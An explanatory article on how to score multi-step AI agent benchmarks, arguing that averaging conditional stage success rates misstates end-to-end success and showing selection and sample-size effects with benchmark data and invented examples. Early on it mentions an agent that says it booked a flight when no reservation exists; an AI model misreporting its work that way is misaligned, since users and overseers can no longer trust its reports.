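# Averaging stage-by-stage success rates when evaluating multi-step AI agents

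## Stages, conditional success and end-to-end success

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, adjusting each one to the results of those before it. Most current agents are language models with access to software tools, or control programs that move a robot. Evaluators test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Many of these tasks are long. A coding agent may have to build a software feature and then extend it several times, and a two-armed robot may have to hold a lid open with one arm while putting a cube into the box with the other. For such tasks, evaluators often publish a success rate for each part as well as for the whole, and sometimes they average the rates of the parts. The relationship between this average and success on the whole task is mostly a matter of counting.

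A *run* is one attempt by one system at one task, from the start until the system finishes or fails. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial", and robotics papers mostly call it an "episode" or "rollout". The guide also distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Likewise, a run passes a part of a task when it meets the evaluator's test for that part, whatever the agent says about its progress.

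These parts are *stages*, the ordered pieces of a task, each with its own test of success. *End-to-end success* is the share of all runs that pass every stage. It is usually the figure a user cares about, but it carries little information about a weak system, which is the main reason for dividing tasks into stages. *DuoBench* (Jülg, Bien and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, divides eleven tasks into three to six stages each for this reason. In its lid-and-cube task, a program that learns one task at a time from human demonstrations and a general-purpose robot model both had an end-to-end success rate of 26.7% over 300 simulated runs. However, the single-task program completed 55% of the stages on average, compared with 39% for the general-purpose model.

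### Counting the runs that remain

Suppose a task has K stages. Write N_0 for the number of runs started and N_k for the number of runs that passed all the stages from 1 to k. These counts can stay level or fall from one stage to the next, and they can never rise. Two rates follow from them:

- The *reach* of stage k is N_k / N_0, the share of all runs that have passed every stage up to and including k. The reach of the last stage is end-to-end success.
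- The *conditional success rate* of stage k is C_k = N_k / N_(k−1), the share of runs that pass stage k among those that passed every earlier stage.

An invented example shows both conditional and end-to-end success. An agent attempts a three-stage task 100 times. Eighty runs pass stage one, 40 of those pass stage two, and 38 of those pass stage three.

| Stage | Runs that enter | Runs that pass | Conditional success rate | Reach |
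|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Two | 80 | 40 | 50% | 40% |
| Three | 40 | 38 | 95% | 38% |

End-to-end success is 38%. For the same 100 runs, the *stage average*, meaning the arithmetic mean of the conditional success rates, is (80 + 50 + 95) / 3 = 75%.

To fill in such a table, an evaluator needs to know only each run's *first failure*, the earliest stage that it does not pass. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) tested language models on the design of optical chips, and its reviewers gave each run a single code, either for its earliest failure or for complete success. The study then reported each outcome both as a share of all runs and as a share of the runs that had reached the stage. In the invented example, 20 runs first fail at stage one, 40 at stage two and 2 at stage three, and 38 have no failure. The failure rate at stage three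 would be 2% of all runs, or 5% of the 40 runs that reached it.

If most runs fail early, few reach the last stage, so a count of failures can make that stage look easy even when it is difficult. The conditional success rate removes this effect by dividing the number of runs that pass a stage by the number that reached it. Jülg and colleagues give this as their reason for reporting it.

### Why the conditional rates multiply to end-to-end success

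In the example 80% × 50% × 95% = 38%, which is the end-to-end figure. With the counts written out, the reason is visible:

(80/100) × (40/80) × (38/40) = 38/100

The 80 in the numerator of the first fraction cancels the 80 in the denominator of the next, and the 40s cancel in the same way. For any number of stages, the intermediate counts cancel and leave N_K / N_0, as long as no denominator is zero.

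The product of the conditional rates equals the end-to-end success rate even when the stages are not independent, that is, when passing one stage affects the chance of passing another. In practice, an agent's stages are rarely independent. The 38 runs that finished may have had the easiest versions of the task, or a poor pass at stage one may have left problems that made stage two fail. The conditional rates already include these effects, because each rate counts only the runs that reached that stage, in whatever condition they reached it. For this reason, *I2O2I-Nav* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robot navigation between buildings, describes the product as a counting identity. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) states the same rule in terms of probability: the chance of passing three stages is the chance of passing the first, times the chance of passing the second given the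 first, times the chance of passing the third given both.

The rule requires all the counts to come from the same runs. Le and Huynh studied a chain of three programs that flags a vulnerable function in C or C++ code, points to the faulty line and explains the fault. They tested the programs on different datasets and with different units of evaluation, so they declined to multiply the results and published no end-to-end figure.

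The identity also describes only runs that have already happened, and using it to predict new runs requires further assumptions. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives a guarantee for new runs. If each stage j succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ_j, where δ_j is the largest failure probability allowed for that stage, then the probability of passing all the stages is at least the product of the terms (1 − δ_j), which is itself at least 1 minus the sum of the δ_j. With three stages and an allowance of 5% each, the product gives at least 85.7% and the simpler sum at least 85%. But the bound on each stage has to hold from *every* correct state that the earlier stages might produce. An observed conditional rate is much weaker because it is an average over the states that happened to come up.

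### A stage that no run reaches

If instead none of the 80 runs that enter stage two passes it, then N_2 = 0 and the conditional success rate of stage three is 0/0. Shu and colleagues specify that such a rate is undefined and must not appear as zero.

No run reached stage three, so there is no evidence about how the agent performs there; it might pass every time or never. A rate of zero would wrongly imply that runs reached the stage and all failed. End-to-end success is still defined and equals zero, because 100 runs started and none finished. The stage average depends on how the evaluator treats stage three. Counting it as zero gives (80 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 26.7%, while leaving it out gives (80 + 0) / 2 = 40% for the same runs.

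Some scores legitimately count an unattempted stage as a failure. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), which tests agents in the game Minecraft, defines its task success rate as the share of *planned* stages that pass, so a stage the agent never attempted stays in the denominator. This score measures how much of the plan the agent completed, not how well it performs a stage once it gets there.

Even when a conditional success rate is defined, it is poorly supported if few runs reach the stage. If two runs reach a stage and both pass, the rate is 100%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 34% to 100%. This is the usual interval for a sample that small, and Jülg and colleagues attach it to their rates. For the 38 passes out of 40 in the original example, it runs from about 83% to 99%. Printing the counts N_0 to N_K beside the rates, as Shu and colleagues ask, lets readers see how many runs support each rate.

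### Three numbers that share the name "stage success"

Papers use "stage success", "stage pass rate" and similar phrases for at least three different quantities. The first is the conditional success rate. The second is the *standalone success rate*, the share of runs that pass a stage when the evaluator tests it alone from a prepared starting point. The third is the share of all runs that pass the stage's own test, regardless of what happened in earlier stages. This can be measured only if runs continue after a failure.

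Extending the invented example shows how much these can differ. Every run now continues to the end, even after failing a stage. Of the 20 runs that failed stage one, 8 pass the stage-two test, which brings the total to 48 passes in 100. Of the 60 runs with some earlier failure, 12 pass the stage-three test, which brings the total to 50 in 100. The evaluator also sets up a correct starting point for stage three and makes 100 fresh attempts from it, of which 70 succeed.

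| Quantity, for stage three | Denominator | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional success rate | the 40 runs that passed stages one and two | 95% |
| Standalone success rate | 100 fresh attempts from a prepared start | 70% |
| Passes of the stage's own test, whatever came before | all 100 runs | 50% |
| Reach | all 100 runs | 38% |

Only the conditional rates are guaranteed to multiply to the end-to-end success rate. In the example, the pass rates that ignore earlier stages are 80%, 48% and 50%, and their product is 19.2%, about half of the true 38%. That product would be right if the stages were independent, meaning that passing one had no bearing on passing the next, but the same runs tend to pass all three.

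Published results show similar gaps. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 73 software features, each developed over two to ten stages. The agent keeps extending its own code, and the evaluators neither undo a failed stage nor tell the agent about it, so the same runs yield several kinds of success rate. Pooled over the agents, 62.7% of runs passed the first stage. When all earlier stages had passed, agents passed a later stage 70.1% of the time. Across all stages, regardless of earlier results, they passed the tests of newly requested behaviour 50.4% of the time. The final feature worked as a whole in 28.5% of runs.

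The 70.1% and the 50.4% are not strictly comparable. The conditional figure, 70.1%, leaves out first stages and is the stricter test because it also requires that existing behaviour still works. It is still higher because the 50.4% includes all the stages that agents built on broken code. Agents met the next stage's tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a passed stage and 22.6% of the time after a failed one. A summary could truthfully give the agents' "stage success" as about 70% or about 50%.

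Standalone rates can differ even more from the other rates. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 could do the statistical comparison at the end of the analysis when given it as a separate task, but no agent configuration passed it in the complete pipeline. This was partly because earlier stages produced poor material, a problem that prepared inputs are designed to remove. Le and Huynh note that in their own chain of programs, a high success rate on correct inputs supplied by the evaluator does not imply a high rate on the inputs that earlier programs produce.

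The names papers give these quantities don't reliably distinguish them, so the denominator is a safer guide. In *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the "stage-wise success rate" is the share of trials that completed at least k stages before the first failure, which is reach. *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (2026) also divides every stage rate by all episodes, despite the word "conditioned" in its title. The "marginal reach" in *Reveree* (2026), a benchmark of agents that reverse-engineer compiled programs, counts every run that got to a stage, even if it missed earlier ones.

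### What the multiplication takes for granted

The counts cancel by simple arithmetic, but the product can be read as the success rate on the task only if the evaluator divided the task into stages that occur in a fixed order and are all required.

The order of the stages matters because a conditional success rate counts only the runs that passed every earlier stage. Suppose an agent can complete two checks in either order, again with invented numbers: 80 of 100 runs pass check A, 45 pass check B, and 40 pass both. If A is listed first, the conditional rates are 80% for A and 50% for B, so the second stage looks like the weak point. If B is listed first, the rates are 45% for B and 89% for A, so the first stage looks weak, although the same 45 runs pass B. The product is 40% in both cases. An arbitrary order therefore doesn't change end-to-end success, but it makes the individual rates close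 to meaningless. Some test procedures enforce an order, as in the robot trials of *Rethinking World-Action Model*, where a stage can begin only after all the preceding ones are complete. In others, the evaluator has to construct one. Jülg and colleagues do this for a sorting task in which two arms pursue separate goals, by setting conditions such as "at least one arm has achieved its goal" for one stage and "both arms have" for a later one.

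The premise that the task requires every stage is false if a run can miss a stage and still succeed. N_K then leaves out some successes. A run can also pass every stage and still fail the task, if the stage tests together cover less than the task does. *FeatureArc* tested the complete feature separately at the end, so both cases can be counted. Of the 730 runs, 525 failed at least one stage, and 14 of those still produced a working feature. The other 205 passed every stage, but the published rates imply that 11 of them failed the final check. So 28.1% of runs passed every stage, and 28.5% produced a working feature. The two rates are close partly because the two kinds of exception happen to be almost equally common.

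## Why the average of conditional rates misstates success

The end-to-end success rate is the product of the stages' conditional success rates, so averaging those rates can give a very different result on a long task. I2O2I-Nav, a benchmark of robot navigation between buildings, is a clear example.

### Four stages between two buildings

In the longest missions in Shu and colleagues' benchmark, a simulated robot starts inside one building and has to reach something inside another, such as a coffee counter. It must leave the first building, follow a supplied route outdoors, find and go through an entrance to the second building, and then find the object named in the instruction. The benchmark uses 3D scans of 20 real places, including schools, offices, housing and a park, covering about 115,600 square metres in total. Each stage starts from the position and orientation in which the previous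 one ended. In every stage except the outdoor one, the robot must also stop to declare the stage complete. The run ends at the first failed stage, so a robot that gets outside but never stops fails the first stage and doesn't attempt the others.

Two systems attempted the same 174 missions with the same two navigation programs, one for the outdoor route and one for everything else. The simpler system, a fixed chain, moves to the next stage whenever the active program signals that its stage is complete. The other, the MODULAR-Agent, first uses a model to check that signal against camera images. If the check fails, the agent can revise its plan up to three times per stage.

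| Stage | Fixed chain: runs passing | Conditional success rate | MODULAR-Agent: runs passing | Conditional success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the building | 52 of 174 | 29.89% | 79 of 174 | 45.40% |
| Follow the outdoor route | 35 of 52 | 67.31% | 63 of 79 | 79.75% |
| Enter the second building | 10 of 35 | 28.57% | 33 of 63 | 52.38% |
| Find the object | 2 of 10 | 20.00% | 7 of 33 | 21.21% |
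| *Stage average* | | 36.4% | | 49.7% |
| *End-to-end success* | 2 of 174 | 1.15% | 7 of 174 | 4.02% |

The paper reports the conditional rates and end-to-end success, but not the stage counts or a stage average. The counts can be calculated from the percentages and the number of missions, because each percentage fits only one whole number of runs. They also reproduce the paper's figures for the mean share of stages completed per mission, which played no part in deriving them. The fixed chain completed 52 + 35 + 10 + 2 = 99 of 696 possible stages, or 14.22%, and the agent completed 182, or 26.15%.

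The agent finished 7 of 174 missions, or 4%, but a reader who saw only its stage average of 49.7% might expect it to finish about half. The stage average is about 12 times the end-to-end success rate for the agent and about 32 times for the fixed chain.

### How far the product falls below the average

End-to-end success is the product of the conditional rates. No rate exceeds 100%, so multiplying by another rate can never increase the product, and end-to-end success can't be higher than the lowest conditional rate. The average is always at least as high as that lowest rate, so it can never be lower than end-to-end success. Object search alone limits the agent's end-to-end success to 21.21%, however well it does at the other stages.

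A tighter limit takes the number of stages into account. Write P for end-to-end success, m for the stage average and K for the number of stages. Then

P ≤ m^K.

If two stages have average rate m, their rates are m + d and m − d for some d, and their product is m² − d², which is at most m². With K stages, we can move a rate above m and a rate below m towards each other by equal amounts until one of them equals m. This keeps the average the same, but the product of the two rates grows because they are closer together. After at most K − 1 such moves, every rate equals m and the product of all the rates is m^K. No move lowers that product, so the original product was at most m^K.

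This limit separates two causes of the gap between average and outcome. Most of the gap comes from having to pass four stages in a row, and would remain even if the agent had no particularly weak stage. If all four of the agent's rates had equalled their average, it would have finished 6.1% of its missions. Its uneven rates account for the rest of the drop, to 4.0%. For the fixed chain, the corresponding figures are 1.8% and 1.15%.

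The gap between the stage average and end-to-end success widens as tasks get longer. A stage average of 90% allows at most 66% end-to-end success over four stages, 35% over ten and 12% over twenty. The same inequality also gives the lowest stage average consistent with a known end-to-end rate. A system called GPT-Policy succeeded in 35.4% of attempts at ten-subgoal tasks in one task group of *LADDER* (2026), a robot manipulation benchmark. If success requires completing all ten subgoals in sequence, the system's conditional rates must have averaged at least 90%.

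Multiplication alone doesn't explain every such decline. In the same group of tasks, the benchmark's low-level policy succeeded in 89.6% of attempts with one subgoal, 28.1% with two and 6.0% with three. A constant rate of 89.6% per subgoal would have given 80% for two and 72% for three, so the additional subgoals must also have been harder than those attempted alone.

The average also depends on how the evaluator divides the task into stages. If Shu and colleagues had added a first stage that every run passes, such as starting to move, the fixed chain's average would have risen from 36.4% to 49.2%, almost the agent's average without the extra stage. End-to-end success would have stayed at 1.15%, because a stage with a 100% pass rate multiplies it by one.

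There is a lower limit as well. For a given average, end-to-end success is lowest when all the failures fall on a single stage, and it then equals 1 − K(1 − m), or zero if that expression is negative. For a four-stage task, the two limits leave these ranges:

| Stage average | Lowest possible end-to-end success | Highest possible end-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 6.3% |
| 75% | 0% | 31.6% |
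| 90% | 60% | 65.6% |
| 95% | 80% | 81.5% |
| 99% | 96% | 96.1% |

For systems that rarely fail, a reader who knows the average and the number of stages can closely estimate end-to-end success. This is impossible when the average is in the middle of the range. An agent whose four stages average 75% could finish almost a third of its runs, if every stage succeeds 75% of the time, or none, if the first three stages always succeed and the last always fails.

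### Which improvements the average rewards

A developer who uses a score to decide what to improve needs to know how much the score rises when each stage improves. Suppose the conditional rate C_k of stage k rises by a small amount Δ while the other rates stay fixed. The average over K stages rises by Δ/K, whichever stage it is. End-to-end success, P, rises by Δ × P/C_k, because P/C_k is the product of all the other rates. The same gain therefore raises end-to-end success most at the weakest stage, where C_k is smallest.

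For the MODULAR-Agent, one extra percentage point in object search would add 0.19 points to end-to-end success, while one extra point on the outdoor route would add only 0.05. Either would raise the stage average by 0.25 points.

The same rule applies to larger changes. Making the outdoor stage perfect would add about 20 points to its conditional rate and raise end-to-end success from 4.0% to 5.0%. Adding the same 20 points to object search would raise end-to-end success to 7.9%. The stage average would be 54.7% in both cases, so a team trying to raise the average would have no reason to prefer the second project and would probably choose the cheaper one. These calculations hold the other rates fixed, but a real improvement may change them because it changes which runs reach the later stages.

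Overall success is the product of the conditional rates, so it depends on the proportional gain at each stage. The agent's conditional rates were 1.52, 1.18, 1.83 and 1.06 times those of the fixed chain. These factors multiply to 3.5, the ratio of the agent's 7 finished missions to the chain's 2. Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving and entering buildings and from the outdoor route, and very little came from object search.

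### A higher average with fewer finished runs

The agent had the higher rate at all four stages. When one system does at least as well as another at every stage, neither the average nor the product can rank it lower. So in the full missions, the average misstates how often the systems succeed but ranks them correctly. It can rank them incorrectly only when each system does better than the other at some stage.

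Two hypothetical systems attempt a four-stage task. System A is very good at the first three stages and poor at the last, while system B is moderately good at all four.

| Stage | A: conditional success rate | A: reach | B: conditional success rate | B: reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Two | 95% | 90% | 70% | 49% |
| Three | 95% | 86% | 70% | 34% |
| Four | 20% | 17% | 70% | 24% |
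| *Stage average* | 76% | | 70% | |

A's average is six points higher than B's, yet in 1,000 runs A would finish about 171 and B about 240. A would finish more runs than B only if its last-stage rate rose above 28%. If A never passed the last stage, it would finish no runs, but its average would be 71%, still above B's 70%.

The published results also contain a small reversal, between two tasks rather than two systems. Shu and colleagues tested shorter, two-stage missions, with 200 of each kind. The fixed chain had conditional rates of 20.50% and 68.29% on missions that lead out of a building and along an outdoor route, and 73.00% and 17.12% on missions that lead along an outdoor route and into a building. The averages are 44.4% and 45.1%, which makes the second kind look slightly easier, but end-to-end success was higher on the first kind, at 14.0% against 12.5%. The two summaries therefore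 rank the same runs in opposite orders, although the difference in end-to-end success is only 28 finished missions against 25, which could easily be chance and is weak evidence of which task is harder.

The same arithmetic applies to the HIV targets of the Joint United Nations Programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS), which are that 95% of people living with HIV know their status, 95% of those who know are on treatment, and 95% of those on treatment have a suppressed viral load. If all three were met exactly, about 86% of people living with HIV would have a suppressed viral load. UNAIDS's *Understanding measures of progress towards the 95–95–95* describes a fictitious country with rates of 95%, 60% and 97%, which average 84%, although only 55% of its people living with HIV have suppressed viral loads. Hindustan Times' *New HIV infections, AIDS deaths hit 30-yr low* gives global rates for the end of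 2025 of 88%, 89% and 95%, which have an average of 91% and a product of 74%. The product agrees with a count in IBTimes UK's *'The Science Has Done Its Part'* (2026), which puts unsuppressed viral loads at about 10.6 million among 41 million people. UNAIDS's *Global HIV Target Setting for 2030* (2025) keeps the three targets and proposes a further one, that 90% of *all* people living with HIV should have a suppressed viral load.

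### The case for the average

A defender of the stage average can say that it summarises a system's skill at the stages it reaches, with each stage counting equally. A team that wants to follow its robots' general progress in navigation may reasonably care about all four abilities, even while almost no mission succeeds. The mathematics above doesn't refute this use of the average, because it concerns the chance of finishing a mission.

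Conditional rates are still a poor way to summarize skill. The object-search rate is based on 10 runs for the fixed chain and 33 for the agent, counting only runs that passed three earlier stages. Standalone tests would measure the ability more directly. The average also hides differences between abilities that matter to such a team. The agent's average is 13 points higher than the fixed chain's, although the two are nearly equal at finding objects.

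Evaluators who want this kind of summary can prevent much of the confusion by labeling it clearly. *DISCERN* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientific work, tests three stages separately in each of its tracks and combines the results with a geometric mean. It reports the arithmetic mean only as an additional check and warns that its scores are not end-to-end success probabilities.

A more practical defence is that end-to-end success can't distinguish between systems when none of them finishes the task. Several benchmarks, including one by Jülg and colleagues, use partial scores for this reason. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests web agents on collecting and presenting knowledge, calls the share of fully correct tasks too coarse on its own for such difficult tasks. Partial scores are also useful in training. *APEX-Agents* (2026) notes that the percentage of criteria passed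 can be more informative there than a pass or fail, because it rewards partial progress.

Evaluators do need a way to compare systems that never finish a task, but the stage average is badly suited to this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that systems C and D each make 100 runs at a three-stage task and neither finishes. Both get 50 runs through stage one. None of C's runs passes stage two, while 5 of D's do and then fail at stage three. D got further, but its average is lower. C's conditional rates are 50%, 0% and undefined, which average 25% if the undefined rate is left out, while D's are 50%, 10% and 0%, which average 20%. D scores lower because it reached a stage that C never attempted. An evaluator could restore the expected order only by wrongly counting C's undefined rate as zero, which reduces C's average to 16.7%.

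The mean share of stages completed avoids this problem because every run and every stage stays in the denominator. It is 16.7% for C and 18.3% for D. In I2O2I-Nav, it is 14.22% for one system and 26.15% for the other, so the comparison is based on 99 and 182 completed stages instead of 2 and 7 finished missions. A benchmark can therefore credit partial progress without averaging conditional rates.

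### What benchmarks publish instead

Few agent benchmarks, if any, use the stage average as their headline score. Those that calculate conditional rates mostly use them for diagnosis. For each system and task, Jülg and colleagues report the success rate, mean progress, and what they call the bottleneck stage, which is the stage with the lowest conditional rate. The nearest equivalent to a stage average is the "continuation rate" of Wang and colleagues, about 70% for coding agents. It pools the later stages, so stages that more runs reach carry more weight. They report it beside the pass rate for the finished feature.

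Other benchmarks average different quantities. *DexArena* (Ping, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests robot hands on 30 stages as separate tasks, so a mean over those results would summarise standalone success rates. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), a study of systems in which several language models work together, counts correct steps over the whole dataset regardless of what came before them. In its example, a system identifies a film and its director but fails to find the director's year of birth. If the final step is correct, the step score credits three steps out of four, but the task still counts as a failure. *HEPTABench* (2026), a high-energy physics benchmark, gives credit for a stage only if the run has passed every earlier stage that the benchmark treats as essential.

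Some benchmarks avoid the problem by using complete success as their main measure. *APEX-Agents* ranks agents by the share of tasks on which the output meets all the criteria, because every criterion is a requirement. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a test of household robots, uses official task success as its primary outcome and reports how often robots reach each subgoal as a supplement. The error is therefore more likely to come from someone averaging a published row of conditional rates than from a benchmark's own headline score.

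Scores based on partial credit can also overstate task success. *HeLM* (2026) studies robot tasks in which the right action depends on what happened earlier, and its main score is the percentage of subtasks completed. That percentage doesn't measure whether the robot followed the required order or stopped when it had finished. Under a strict measure of task success, the scores of the paper's comparison systems fall to nearly zero on most tasks.

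## How the runs that reach a later stage distort its rate

The runs that reach a later stage are rarely a fair sample of the ones that started. Runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so most of the remaining runs are on easier tasks. This can make the later stages look easier than they are.

Suppose an agent makes one run at each of 1,000 two-stage tasks. It has a 90% chance of passing each stage on half of the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half, so the two stages are equally hard on every task.

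| Tasks | Runs started | Runs passing stage one | Runs passing stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 450 | 405 |
| Hard | 500 | 150 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 450 |
| *Conditional success rate, all tasks* | | 60% | 75% |

Stage two appears 15 points easier only because the mix of tasks has changed. Easy tasks account for half of the runs that enter stage one and three quarters of those that enter stage two. A third stage of the same difficulty would have a success rate of 84%, and the rates for further stages would approach 90% as the hard tasks dropped out. Multiplying the rates still gives the true end-to-end success rate, 60% × 75% = 45%, but the 75% does not measure the agent's ability at stage two across all the tasks.

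This selection effect may help explain why the coding agents in FeatureArc did better at later stages than at first stages, counting only runs that had passed every earlier stage. The later requests may instead have been easier, which would produce the same pattern. Selection could also change the mix of agents, because the results pool ten of them and the stronger ones reach later stages more often. Wang and colleagues report that the agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6% of first stages. It therefore accounted for about 13% of the runs that passed, compared with 10% of the first-stage attempts.

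### An improvement that lowers the average

Selection can also make the stage average fall when a system improves. In another invented example, a system attempts 100 easy and 100 hard tasks. It passes both stages on every easy task. On the hard tasks, 10 runs pass stage one, and 1 of those passes stage two. After stage one improves, 30 of the hard-task runs pass it, and 3 of those pass stage two.

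| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 110 of 200 (55.0%) | 130 of 200 (65.0%) |
| Stage two | 101 of 110 (91.8%) | 103 of 130 (79.2%) |
| *Stage average* | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| *End-to-end success* | 50.5% | 51.5% |

The system is no worse at stage two. It still passes all the easy tasks that reach that stage and one in ten of the hard ones. Its pooled rate falls by more than 12 points because 30 hard tasks now reach stage two instead of 10. A developer who saw only the stage rates might look for a fault in stage two that doesn't exist.

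This doesn't require such extreme numbers. Suppose one more run passes stage k and then fails at stage k+1. The rate of stage k rises by 1/N_(k−1). The rate of stage k+1 falls by C_(k+1)/(N_k + 1), because one more run has entered it and none has passed. The average therefore falls whenever

C_(k+1) > (N_k + 1)/N_(k−1),

where the right-hand side is the new rate of stage k. In other words, a run that gets one stage further lowers the average if the stage where it now fails has a higher success rate than the one it has just passed.

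The fixed chain in I2O2I-Nav meets this condition at its first stage. If one more robot had left the building and then failed on the outdoor route, the first stage's success rate would have risen from 29.9% to 30.5% and the second's would have fallen from 67.3% to 66.0%. The stage average would have dropped from 36.4% to 36.3%.

An evaluator who can group tasks by difficulty can correct for the changing mix by calculating each group's rate separately and combining the rates with fixed weights. With equal weights for easy and hard tasks, stage two in the invented example scores 55% both before and after the improvement, while stage one rises from 55% to 65%, so the average rises from 55% to 60%, as it should. However, the product of the adjusted rates no longer equals the end-to-end success rate, and if no run from a group reaches stage two, that group has no stage-two rate to include.

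### Comparing two systems at a late stage

The same difficulty arises when comparing two competing systems. The system that is better at early stages gets more of the hard tasks through to the later stages, which lowers its success rates there. A lower late-stage rate is therefore weak evidence of lower ability when the two systems reached that stage on different tasks.

One remedy is to compare the systems only on tasks where both reached the stage. Suppose the 10 hard tasks on which the earlier system reached stage two are among the 30 on which the improved system did. The comparison then covers 110 tasks, and the earlier system passes 101 of them. If the improved system passes one in ten of the shared hard tasks, it also passes 101, and the apparent decline disappears.

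This comparison discards 20 hard tasks that only the better system reached, so it describes performance only on the tasks that the weaker system could handle. It also leaves fewer runs, and the number shrinks further with every system added. The starting conditions can still differ, because one robot may arrive facing a doorway while another arrives facing a wall.

In I2O2I-Nav, the fixed chain reached the object search in only 10 missions, so a comparison limited to missions where both it and the MODULAR-Agent reached that stage would include at most 10.

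The two-stage missions allow a better comparison. In the 200 that begin outdoors and end inside a building, the chain reached the entrance stage 146 times and the agent 143 times, as calculated from the percentages that Shu and colleagues report. Both used the same program for the outdoor route, so they probably reached the entrance stage in many of the same missions, and the counts mean they must have done so in at least 89. The chain then passed that stage 25 times and the agent 65 times. Selection is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

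On missions from indoors to outdoors, 85 of the agent's runs and 41 of the chain's reached the outdoor stage. The agent's success rate there was 72%, and the chain's was 68%. If the agent's additional runs were on harder missions, this small lead understates its advantage.

### How little a late rate can establish

Early failures also leave few runs for measuring a late stage. If 80% of the runs that enter each stage pass it, an evaluator has to start about 745 runs for 100 to reach the tenth stage.

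In the four-stage missions, the fixed chain passed 2 of its 10 object searches and the MODULAR-Agent passed 7 of its 33. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 6% to 51% for the chain and 11% to 38% for the agent. Each interval contains the underlying success rates that would put the observed share within 1.96 standard errors, the usual allowance for chance. The intervals overlap too much to tell which system is better at finding objects. The first-stage rates include all 174 missions, and their intervals don't overlap: 24% to 37% for the chain and 38% to 53% for the agent.

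The stage average gives the two stages equal weight anyway. One more success among the chain's ten object searches would have raised its average by 2.5 points.

More runs help, but it matters whether they are on new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the randomness of repeated attempts from differences between tasks. Let ρ be an agent's true chance of success on a task, and let τ² be the variance of ρ across tasks. For M independently chosen tasks with N runs each, the variance of the mean success rate is

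(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M,

where E denotes the average over tasks. Increasing N shrinks only the second term.

For stage one of the invented mix of 90% and 30% tasks, τ² is 0.09 and E[ρ(1 − ρ)] is 0.15. One run at each of 1,000 tasks gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The same number of runs split evenly over ten tasks gives 9.6 points, and more repeats of those ten tasks could not bring it below 9.5. Likewise, rerunning the ten missions in which the fixed chain reached the final stage would provide a lot of information about those ten but little about the other 164. A Wilson interval that treated all the repeats as independent would be far too narrow.

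Pooling early and late steps gives evaluators a larger sample, but it can hide the problem they are looking for. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, compared agents' stated confidence with their actual success over runs of up to 50 steps. Pooling all the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

### Whether agents become more or less likely to fail

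Selection also makes it harder to tell whether an agent's chance of failing changes as a run gets longer. Researchers often study this with survival analysis, a set of statistical methods used in medicine to study the time until death or relapse. Its central quantity is the *hazard*, the failure rate at a given step among runs that have not yet failed. When the steps are stages, the hazard is one minus the conditional success rate. The Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard estimate of the share of runs that have not yet failed, is calculated by multiplying conditional survival rates, in the same way that conditional success rates are multiplied to get end-to-end success. It can also include runs that stop for reasons other than failure, counting them until they stop.

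*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied these methods to 84,540 runs of a game based on the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could keep waiting for a large reward or take a smaller one, which ended the game and counted as failure. Agents gave impulsive reasons for 42.6% of failures in the first six steps and 16.0% in the last six, where the most common reason was weighing costs and benefits.

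The agents may have changed during the game, but so may the mix of agents still playing. Impulsive reasons were most common in models whose failures came early, such as GPT-OSS-20B, while cost-benefit reasons dominated in more reliable models such as Claude 3 Haiku. As the early-failing models dropped out, the balance of reasons would have shifted even if no model changed. For the failure rates themselves, Bogdanov and colleagues used a regression with separate terms for step, model and experimental condition. This adjusts for the differences they recorded but not for others.

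The best-known data on this question come from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, expressed as the time people need for them. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant failure rate per human-minute explained the results reasonably well. Each agent would then have a half-life, so one that succeeded on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. The task length at which an agent succeeded 80% of the time would be about 32% of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% length of 15 minutes and a 50% length of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25%.

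*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is 4 to 6 times shorter than the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. A constant hazard, or failure rate among runs still going, implies a ratio of about 3. Measured success therefore falls faster on short tasks and more slowly on long ones than a constant hazard predicts. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the earlier constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted Weibull curves, exp(−(t/s)^k), to the success rates. The scale s sets how quickly success falls with task length t, and the shape k is below 1 when the hazard falls and above 1 when it rises. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6.

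But these curves compare short tasks with long ones and don't follow the failure rate within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape, as Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote. In the invented mix of 90% and 30% tasks, the failure rate is constant on each task, but the pooled rate falls from 40% to 25% to 16% over three stages.

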